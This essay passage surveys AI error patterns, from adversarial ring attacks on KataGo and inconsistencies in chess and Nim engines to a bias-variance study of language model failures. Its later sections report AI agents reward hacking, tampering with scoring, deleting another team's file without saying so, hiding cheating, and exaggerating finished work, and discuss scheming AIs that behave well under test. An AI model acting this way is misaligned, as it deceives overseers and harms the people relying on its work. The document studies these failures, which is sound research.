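The defences partly worked. The separately trained attacker nearly always lost at 4,096 visits, a level at which the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time. Stopping a known attack also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), while training the attackers took 5,114. But each repair gave little protection beyond the attacks that had prompted it. Humans see the different rings as the same problem, and anyone who can handle one can handle the rest.

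Tseng and colleagues propose finding new attacks more efficiently so that a program can train on many more of them, training it against a varied population of opponents, and letting it keep updating while it is under attack. They also mention a 2024 program combining both types of network, which handled a set of ring positions better than a purely convolutional one but was still vulnerable. Their own tests stop at May 2024 and leave out a larger KataGo network released that month.

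### Why rings?

Wu suspects that the network miscounts liberties. To assess whether a group is safe, the network has to pass information about the group's liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can circle repeatedly, and if the network can't detect when it has returned to its starting point, the same liberties will be counted several times. The network then rates the ring as very safe when it is about to be captured.

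Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They compared pairs of positions in which changing a stone or two broke the ring without changing which groups were safe. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few of the 256 channels of one layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. This fits Wu's explanation, though it would also fit other explanations of KataGo's errors with rings.

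Convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points, so they seemed a likely cause of the weakness. The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that they are the whole cause. It had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better, but it misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board, which has far fewer points to track.

That leaves self-play as a likely cause, or else something about deep learning in general. When KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way. Neither tries to trap one, so few training games show that a ring can be in danger. This would be a common error, a mistake that several copies or checkers make together because they share a cause. In Tseng and colleagues' training runs, both types of network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger at ordinary Go, so more of the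 same training is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Fewer errors than professionals

Go programs still play well despite this weakness. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues compared 200 games between programs with 200 recent games between professionals. They counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points compared with the best move KataGo could find at 1,000 visits.

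Cerioli and colleagues followed each game only until one side's chance of winning rose above 90%, because a program that is winning easily will give up points to play safe, and one that is hopelessly behind often plays on with desperate moves where a human would resign. In these contested positions, the programs erred on 2.1% of moves and the professionals on 4.4%. When later moves were included, the rates were 21.0% for the programs and 5.0% for the professionals. If errors were independent, a program would get through 50 contested moves without one about 35% of the time, and a professional about 11%.

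The two percentages are only roughly comparable. The programs came from computer tournaments and ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so a sample of only the best might have done better. Their games also left the contested range early, often soon after the opening, when professionals make almost no errors either. This lowers the programs' average error rate, although their rate stayed low in later phases while the professionals' climbed towards 15%. Cerioli and colleagues also used KataGo to identify errors, and they acknowledge that it may favour programs built like it and can misjudge certain groups. Any blunder that KataGo missed would not have counted as an error.

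The low average is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results. Tournament opponents weren't building rings, so a study of their games could hardly detect what happens when someone does.

### Superhuman but not efficient

Efficiency relative to humans rules out errors that people could predict, and KataGo makes one. Someone who knows the trick can reliably predict that KataGo will overestimate the safety of a ring. Superhuman average play therefore doesn't imply efficiency, even in a game with fixed rules, complete information and an opponent who is always trying to win. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because these features should make it one of the easier settings for building a program without such flaws.

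They propose a related standard, called "human-robust". A program fails if a person of ordinary skill, playing some of its moves in its place, would reliably turn a loss into a win without hindsight. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses which moves to hand over. All the defended programs failed, since an amateur would have captured the group inside the ring. This test is harsher than efficiency in one respect, because the observer tells the person when to step in. But people hardly need that help against KataGo, since a ring is easy to recognise.

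Humans couldn't always predict this error. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the error. Some people in computer Go seem to have known that programs misjudge rings, but not that a player could produce rings reliably. For three years, a player who saw KataGo make an odd move was right to assume that the move was probably good. So failing to find an AI's predictable errors is only weak evidence that it has none. An AI's efficiency relative to what people know today can also disappear when they learn something new.

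Finding the weakness also required conditions that an opponent of a superintelligence might not have. The adversary that discovered the ring strategy played about a million games and used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It could lose without consequence, and KataGo did not learn from repeated losses. Someone facing a superintelligence might get only one attempt, unless they could practise on a copy or on a similar system with the same flaw. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

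A system that kept learning could correct its weaknesses between attempts. A little extra training protected KataGo against known attacks, but not against new versions of them. However, KataGo can learn only from positions and results. Nobody can explain to it what a ring is, whereas a novice who hears the explanation once can avoid every version of the trick. A more general AI could read Wang and colleagues' paper and might then look for similar mistakes in its own play. How much that would help depends on whether it could use the explanation to judge positions better during a game.

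## Chess engines and Nim: errors that can be checked

People discovered KataGo's trouble with rings because it lost games. Most of a superhuman program's mistakes don't show up this way, because its opponents are too weak to punish them. Looking for bad moves doesn't help much either, because when a chess engine and a grandmaster disagree about a move, the grandmaster is usually wrong.

It is easy to prove that chess engines make mistakes, but hard to find which moves were mistakes. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when an engine plays itself, White wins some games and Black wins others. If both sides played perfectly, every game would have the same result.

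### Engines that contradict themselves

If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and you can tell without knowing any football. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for similar contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers let it search 400 positions before each rating, which is enough for superhuman play.

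They used four checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the rating.
- Playing the move that Leela considers best should barely change the rating.
- Giving White's position to Black and Black's to White shouldn't change the rating for the player to move.
- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating.

The last check needs positions without pawns, which are rare in real games, so Fluri and colleagues generated them at random with the same four pieces on each side. The other positions came from games between masters.

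| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

A gap of 0.5 is the difference between an even game and a 75% chance of winning in Leela's estimate, if we ignore draws. About 180 of the rotated or reflected boards had a gap that large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate was 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

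Eight times as much search reduced failures on the recommended-move check by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. If that trend continued, a thousandfold reduction would take roughly two thousand to half a million times as much search.

Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures. They started with 1,000 random boards, kept those with the largest contradictions, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. This found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling, though fewer small ones. The failure rate in a random sample is therefore a poor guide to how many failures an opponent could find by searching.

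An engine that rated every position as even would pass all four checks and play terribly, so passing them doesn't show that an engine is good. Fluri and colleagues also found that two versions of Stockfish could differ in consistency even when they were equally strong. One version used a neural network, and the other used handwritten rules and was given about fifty times as much search to match the first one's strength. The version with handwritten rules was more consistent on most of the checks, apparently because of the extra search.

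Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, doubt that contradictions in Stockfish's ratings reveal real faults. They reproduced the results of an earlier study that had found many contradictions, but that study had used many artificial positions and limited Stockfish to looking ten half-moves ahead. On positions from real games, at a depth of 20, most of the large contradictions disappeared. In one of Carlsen's games, Stockfish at that depth put White ahead by 0.66 of a pawn, but on the mirrored board it put the same side ahead by 2.17. Beyond a depth of about 25, the two ratings agreed. Martin and colleagues then gave Stockfish up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions, and the contradictions eventually stopped in every one.

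They traced many of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Mirroring the board changes the order, which changes the lines of play that the search cuts off early. When they forced the order to match, the gap disappeared in 95% of the artificial positions that had shown one at a depth of 10, but in only about 10% at a depth of 20. They call this a feature rather than a bug, because a fix would slow Stockfish down without making it play better.

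That is a good argument for leaving Stockfish as it is. It also fits Russell and Subramanian's point that the best program for a limited machine will still make mistakes. But Carlsen's position can't be worth both 0.66 and 2.17 pawns to the same side, and an engine that has to move at a depth of 20 will act on one of those numbers. Leela searches differently from Stockfish, so the explanation may not cover its failures.

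It is less clear whether contradictions make an engine inefficient relative to humans. Someone who sees only one rating can't tell whether it is too high or too low. If they also see the rating of the mirrored board, they can guess that the correct rating lies between the two, which would make the higher one too high. But this guess relies on the engine's own ratings, and the engine could run the same check if it were worth the time.

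### Endgames with known answers

In any chess position, either White can force a win, or Black can, or best play leads to a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that for most positions, neither people nor engines can work out which of these is true. But when few pieces remain, a computer can work backwards from every checkmate and record the correct result of every position. These records, called tablebases, are complete for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. They can be used to identify mistakes, which are moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

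Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared both engines with tablebases on about 18 million positions with three to five pieces. They first made the engines choose a move without searching ahead. Stockfish gave away the win in 1.47% of the winning positions and the draw in 1.67% of the drawn ones, while Leela did so in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some endgames were much harder, and with a bishop and a knight against a single pawn, Stockfish lost 7.5% of the positions it could have drawn.

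Some of the mistakes look easy to avoid. When Stockfish had a queen and a rook against a pawn, 87% of its mistakes came in positions where it was attacking the pawn, which human players rarely fail to capture. Searching just 400 positions removed most of the mistakes in the four endgames that Sadmine and colleagues retested. They had set both engines to a rating of 2850, about the level of the best humans and far below Stockfish's full strength, so the error rates they measured are probably higher than those of the engines people use.

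Haque and colleagues tested a stronger version of Leela, which was rated 3062 when using search, higher than any human. On positions with four pieces, its network made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than an early version of the same network. A small search eliminated most of the remaining mistakes, but not all. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela ranked the drawing move first until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

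They also tested KataGo on Go endgames that break up into separate regions. Mathematicians can solve each region exactly and combine the answers. In each of 120 positions, White could win by half a point with perfect play. An exact solver playing White won all 120 games against KataGo. When KataGo played White, it lost 11. In one position it searched up to 200,000 nodes without finding the only winning move, and estimated its chance of winning at roughly a third, when it should have been 100%. These positions came from puzzles designed to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how often KataGo errs in ordinary endgames. But the solver didn't need a trick like the ring, because KataGo lost by misjudging positions that exact analysis can solve.

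### Nim

Some games have a complete solution that fits in a paragraph. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn a player takes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. To find the winning move, write each number in binary and count the 1s in each column:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
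|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 2 (even) | 5 (odd) |

The winning strategy is to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Here the eights and ones columns each have an odd number. Only the heap of nine has a 1 in the eights column, and changing both of its 1s to 0 means taking the whole heap. The opponent must then change some heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make the columns even again. An empty board has only even columns, so the opponent can never empty it, and the first player will take the last counter.

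In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Nim. Like KataGo, each program combined a neural network with search and learned by playing against itself.

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | How often the network predicted the right winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 90% |
| The same and 11 | 46,080 | over 60% |
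| The same and 11, 13 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

On the smallest board, the trained network gave 97.9% of its probability to the correct first move. But if the first player wrongly takes two counters from the heap of seven, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of nine. The network gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The search ran more than four million simulations, about a thousand for every position in the game, but it tried the winning move only about nine times and didn't correct the error.

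On the largest board, the network rated all the first moves about equally. Three of them win, and after four million simulations two of those had each received only about 1% of the search. (Zhou and Riis give the third as taking seven from the heap of nine, but by the binary rule it is taking three. In a solved game, anyone can check the checkers.)

Zhou and Riis blame parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. You can make a decent guess about who is ahead in chess with a tenth of the board covered, but if one digit in a long row of 0s and 1s is covered, you can't tell from the rest whether the number of 1s is odd. A neural network usually learns by finding partial patterns and improving them, but a partial pattern doesn't help with parity. Self-play makes this worse because the program labels a position as winning if the player who faced it went on to win, and that label is often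 wrong when both players are weak. The network learns from the bad labels and then misdirects the search that produces the next batch of games.

Two control experiments support this explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network on the five-heap board with a table that stores a separate answer for each position. The table came to choose the right move 80% of the time, about twice as often as the network. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which does not depend on parity, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

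But the table predicted winners no better than the network did, so parity may not fully explain the programs' difficulties. The programs were also small, with 50 to 100 simulations per move during training, and their networks weren't designed to ignore the order of the heaps. Zhou and Riis don't claim that mastering Nim is impossible for programs of this kind.

### Winning from the start and playing correctly everywhere

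A program can win a game every time without understanding most of it. Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an "expert" if it finds a correct move in every position that could arise. Their example is a board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. After that, every heap has a single counter and neither player has a real choice left, so a player can be a champion by memorising one move. But if the opponent has moved first and the heap of two is still there, the right move depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even, so an expert has to count them.

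Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured both kinds of skill. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four, which computers have solved, and on Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces out of a rectangular bar and try to avoid a poisoned corner. An exact solver then marked every move. In 60 games of Connect Four that the program played against itself, it never got through a whole game without a mistake, and it usually made its first one within the opening couple of moves. It agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves in these games but on only 59% in positions reached by random play. (The solver prefers quicker wins, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win.)

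Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. On a 10 by 11 Chomp board, the new program played all 60 of its games perfectly, while the original had played none perfectly. But when they gave the new program 35 positions from random play, it chose a wrong move in six. Its games alone would have suggested that it had mastered Chomp. The program's play also improved in Connect Four, but it still didn't play a perfect game. This training also requires a solver, which most problems don't have.

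A wrong rating of a position, like those that Fluri and colleagues found, needn't lead to a wrong move. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes an AlphaZero program that played a solved game optimally but predicted the wrong winner in many positions that it had rarely or never encountered. In some of these positions, it chose the winning move while predicting a loss.

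### What the errors cost

One reply is that these errors rarely change the result of a game. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski reports a match of 38,184 games between Stockfish and a copy of itself that could look up the correct result of any position with seven or fewer pieces. The version without the lookup scored 49.74%, so perfect knowledge of these endgames added about a quarter of a percentage point to the other version's score. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), the Nim results are also not a criticism of what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

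In ordinary play this reply seems right.

 

The match doesn't show how Stockfish would do against an opponent who steers towards positions it misplays, as the attackers did with KataGo. Serious errors also occur in real games. Zhou and Riis describe a game against Stockfish in which Leela could have forced checkmate in five moves. Leela missed the first move, and a later search of more than a million positions didn't find it either, although a conventional chess search would have found it almost at once.

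Another reply is that a general AI wouldn't have to play Nim by intuition. It could derive the binary rule, or remember it, and write a short program:

```python
def winning_move(heaps):
    total = 0
    for h in heaps:
        total ^= h              # add in binary without carrying
    for i, h in enumerate(heaps):
        if h ^ total < h:
            return i, h - (h ^ total)   # which heap, how many to take
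    return None                 # every move loses
```

This program plays Nim perfectly on a board of any size, and the AI could have a proof checker confirm that it does. So a general AI's weaknesses can't be inferred from what its networks do unaided, because an AI that can write and run programs is limited by its intuition only when it relies on that intuition.

But this works only for problems with an exact method that the AI can find and run. Nobody knows such a method for a full game of chess, and most decisions outside games don't have one either. The AI also has to realise that it needs the method. The Nim network assigned 97.4% to a losing move, so its confidence would not have revealed the mistake. Its prediction of the winner would have, because it rated the position after that move as almost certainly lost.

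## Language models: consistent failures or random ones?

KataGo misjudges rings in game after game, which is why people can exploit it. Language models often fail less predictably. If you ask one the same hard question twice, it may be right once and wrong once, or wrong in two different ways. This matters for arguments about dangerous AI, because an AI trying to take power would have to work toward the same goal for a long time, and scattered mistakes don't lead consistently toward any goal.

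In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", the idea that agents generally behave less coherently as they get smarter. The usual story of AI disaster assumes a "supercoherent" machine, one that pursues a single goal more consistently than any person or institution. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, constantly undermine themselves, and because language models that misbehaved rarely seemed to be pursuing some other clear goal. An incoherent AI would at least give more warning, since its faults would be obvious throughout development, whereas a supercoherent one might seem cooperative until it turned on people.

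To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked four acquaintances to list a total of 60 machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entities that one group thought smarter were those the other group thought less coherent. The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so the people ranking coherence may not all have been judging the same thing.

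Sohl-Dickstein called this survey a pilot experiment and suggested that people may find clever creatures harder to understand. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things whose purpose we can't see. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that the survey's idea of coherence favours simple reactions. A thermostat seems to pursue one goal perfectly, but only in the narrow setting it was built for.

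Even if the pattern is real, a less coherent agent could still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, an AI that had ten times a person's ability but wasted two-thirds of it would achieve over three times as much as a person who wasted nothing.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

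Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later measured the behaviour of language models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes from attempt to attempt:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Error incoherence is the share of the error that is variance. For a set of questions $q_i$, it is

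$$\text{Error incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}.$$

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and 1 if the model is right on average and every error is a departure from that average.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

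| Test | What the model does | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) or general knowledge (MMLU) | Probability placed on wrong answers |
| SWE-bench | Fixes faults in real software, in 500 tasks | Automated checks that the code fails |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions on topics such as being shut down | Departure from the answer labelled as safe |

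The arithmetic is simplest for the software tasks. If a model's code passes a check in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is $p$. Over many checks of equal weight, it is the probability that, after a randomly chosen failure, the model would pass the same check if it tried again.

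Two models with the same score can differ in error incoherence. For example, two models might both pass half of their checks on average, but one that always passes the first of two checks and always fails the second has an error incoherence of 0, while one that passes each check half the time has an error incoherence of 0.5.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version for probabilities. Let $y$ be the correct answer, $f$ the probabilities that the model gives on one attempt, and $\bar f$ a kind of average of $f$ over all attempts. Then

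$$\text{Error} = D(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term, which takes the place of squared bias, is how far the model's typical answer is from the truth. The second is how far single attempts stray from the typical answer.

### Longer reasoning, larger models

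On every kind of task, every frontier model's errors were more incoherent when it reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected and switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median for that question. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts.

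This controls for how hard a question is, but a later critic offered another explanation. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one could end at any of them. Long attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. The correlation would still help people judge when to distrust a model, but it would be weaker evidence of what long reasoning does to a model.

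The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their error incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

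Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. Telling models to reason for longer also helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4. But averaging requires being able to start again, which an AI can't do after an action such as emailing a customer.

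### Small networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also asked whether a model learns which goal to pursue before it learns to pursue it consistently. In their toy problem, the goal was to reach the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl, 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. An ordinary optimisation program generated 20,000 paths towards the bottom, each of 4,096 small steps. The researchers then trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step from its current position, writing out the numbers digit by digit as a language model would.

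Each trained network then had to descend on its own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. The larger networks ended closer to the bottom. Their bias had fallen much more than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the right goal faster than they had learned to follow it reliably.

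I would be a stretch to apply this to an AI with goals of its own.

Every path in the training data led to the same place, so the networks had no wrong goal to learn. Each network always took its most probable step, so it would repeat the same path from the same starting point. The variance in this experiment is therefore between starting points, whereas in the language-model tests it is between attempts at one task.

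### A share of a small error

Error incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors and leaves out how large they are. Compare two models:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

Model B is far more "incoherent", but few people would call it the hot mess, because its error is 200 times smaller than A's and even its variance is about 44 times smaller. If the models were archers and the units were square metres, A's arrows would land around a point 40 cm from the centre of the target, with a typical scatter of 20 cm, and B's would land around a point 1 cm from the centre, with a scatter of 3 cm.

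Error incoherence also doesn't measure whether an agent's preferences are coherent. The tea drinker who pays to trade in a circle has incoherent preferences but makes the same bad trades every time, so their error incoherence is 0.

### The dispute over "coherence"

A blogger writing as RobertM made the same point about small errors in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high "incoherence" should reassure anyone that it wouldn't coherently pursue goals against human interests. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM accused the researchers of giving "incoherence" a technical definition and then drawing conclusions that depended on its ordinary meaning.

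RobertM also thought that the paper had emphasised the size results selectively, since in most experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In the toy problem, the small networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they lacked ability, so their failures are little evidence about an AI that can do what people want but is inclined to do something else. A commenter added that in some games the best strategy is to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a measure that treats variation between attempts as noise could classify perfect play as incoherent.

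One of the researchers replied that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher listed two other kinds of coherence that the study hadn't covered: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence.

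Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, but defended the research. Sohl-Dickstein argued that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. If a model's rare failures were mostly variance, any unwanted goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same across copies or over time. Sohl-Dickstein also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, and noted that error incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons. But those two were the opinion survey and the toy problem, and results were mixed in the third, which measured actual language models.

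The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls its measure "error-incoherence". An earlier abstract reported that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become", while the new version reports that their failures become more incoherent. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship between incoherence and intelligence inconsistent and describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. The paper's abstract still predicts that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

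A commenter who defended the paper gave the best case for taking that prediction seriously. If training produces a powerful general ability to achieve goals before it settles which goal the AI has, then the AI should usually fail people in the same way, because it has a goal and is able to pursue it. If the failures of capable models mostly vary, that counts against this account. But the commenter thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AIs will be confused rather than scheming.

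Scheming is especially hard for this method to detect. An AI that behaved well in tests so that it could pursue its own goal later would make only ordinary mistakes during those tests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Those failures do fit the definition of bias, but researchers would see the bias only if they measured the AI's behavior when it acted on its goal.

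### Failures that lean one way

Hägele and colleagues note that a model can also fail consistently because its training objective differs from what its designers intended. They count this mismatch as one part of bias and the model's departure from the objective as the other. Better training should reduce that departure, along with the variance, but it won't reduce the mismatch, because a more capable model will pursue a badly chosen objective more reliably. The researchers believe their tests had little of this problem, since the tasks had well-defined answers.

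Developers can't always score a task so cleanly, and a model may then learn to satisfy the scoring without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan published measurements of it in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it.

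| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to a December 2026 report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

These averages don't show how consistently each model cheated. Gemini 3.8 Flash might have cheated in about 63% of its attempts at every scenario, or always in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. If we count cheating as an error and assume that each model cheated equally often in every scenario, error incoherence is 1 minus the cheating rate, or about 0.37 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.99 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

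So by this measure Astra's cheating would be almost entirely random, although only its timing is random. If a shop assistant steals from the till on one day in a hundred, chosen by lottery, nobody can predict which day the till will be short, but the thefts never leave extra money in it. Errors in the same direction also don't cancel out. If 1,000 progress reports are each wrong by one percentage point in a random direction, their average will typically be off by about 0.03 points, but if every report overstates progress by one point, the average will be one point too high, however many reports there are.

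Several sources suggest that models often cheat knowingly. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they seemed to know that users didn't want them to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while referring to instructions not to. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

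Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Averaging wouldn't remove this kind of shared error, because the agents' mistakes are no longer independent.

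### Seeking apparent success

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes a broader tendency. It is one researcher's account, published by the AI safety organisation, of working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The tasks were mostly difficult and hard to check, and the models often ran unsupervised for a long time. The models exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

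In one small research project, which included reproducing an earlier paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. Models tended to skip the harder parts, where failure would have been most visible. When the researcher asked whether a model had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. A second copy acting as a reviewer helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes persuaded it that the work was done.

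Redwood tentatively calls this "apparent-success-seeking". The models seem to aim at looking successful, probably because training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked good to the grader. Redwood suspects the behavior comes from a mix of habits that did well in training, along with something like motivated reasoning. It doesn't think the models have a coherent misaligned goal or are sabotaging the work on purpose.

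If so, a model's failures can be biased in one direction without the model pursuing a single goal. The hot mess hypothesis contrasts an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal with one whose failures serve no consistent purpose, and this behaviour fits neither description well.

The account is less systematic than the other evidence. Redwood's researcher didn't count failures over a fixed set of tasks, and says this unusual way of using the models probably made the problem more common and more visible. It is also sometimes unclear whether a model cut corners or just couldn't do the work. But an experienced user can notice failures that an automated test would miss, and a test can count only the cheating its designers know how to recognise.

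### What to expect from stronger systems

Stronger models will probably make fewer errors, both consistent and random, on any given task. Hägele and colleagues' results suggest that on long tasks near the limit of the models' ability, many of the remaining failures will differ from one attempt to the next. Where training rewards the appearance of success, I expect more of the remaining failures to be biased towards looking like successes, since stronger models are better at producing that appearance.

 

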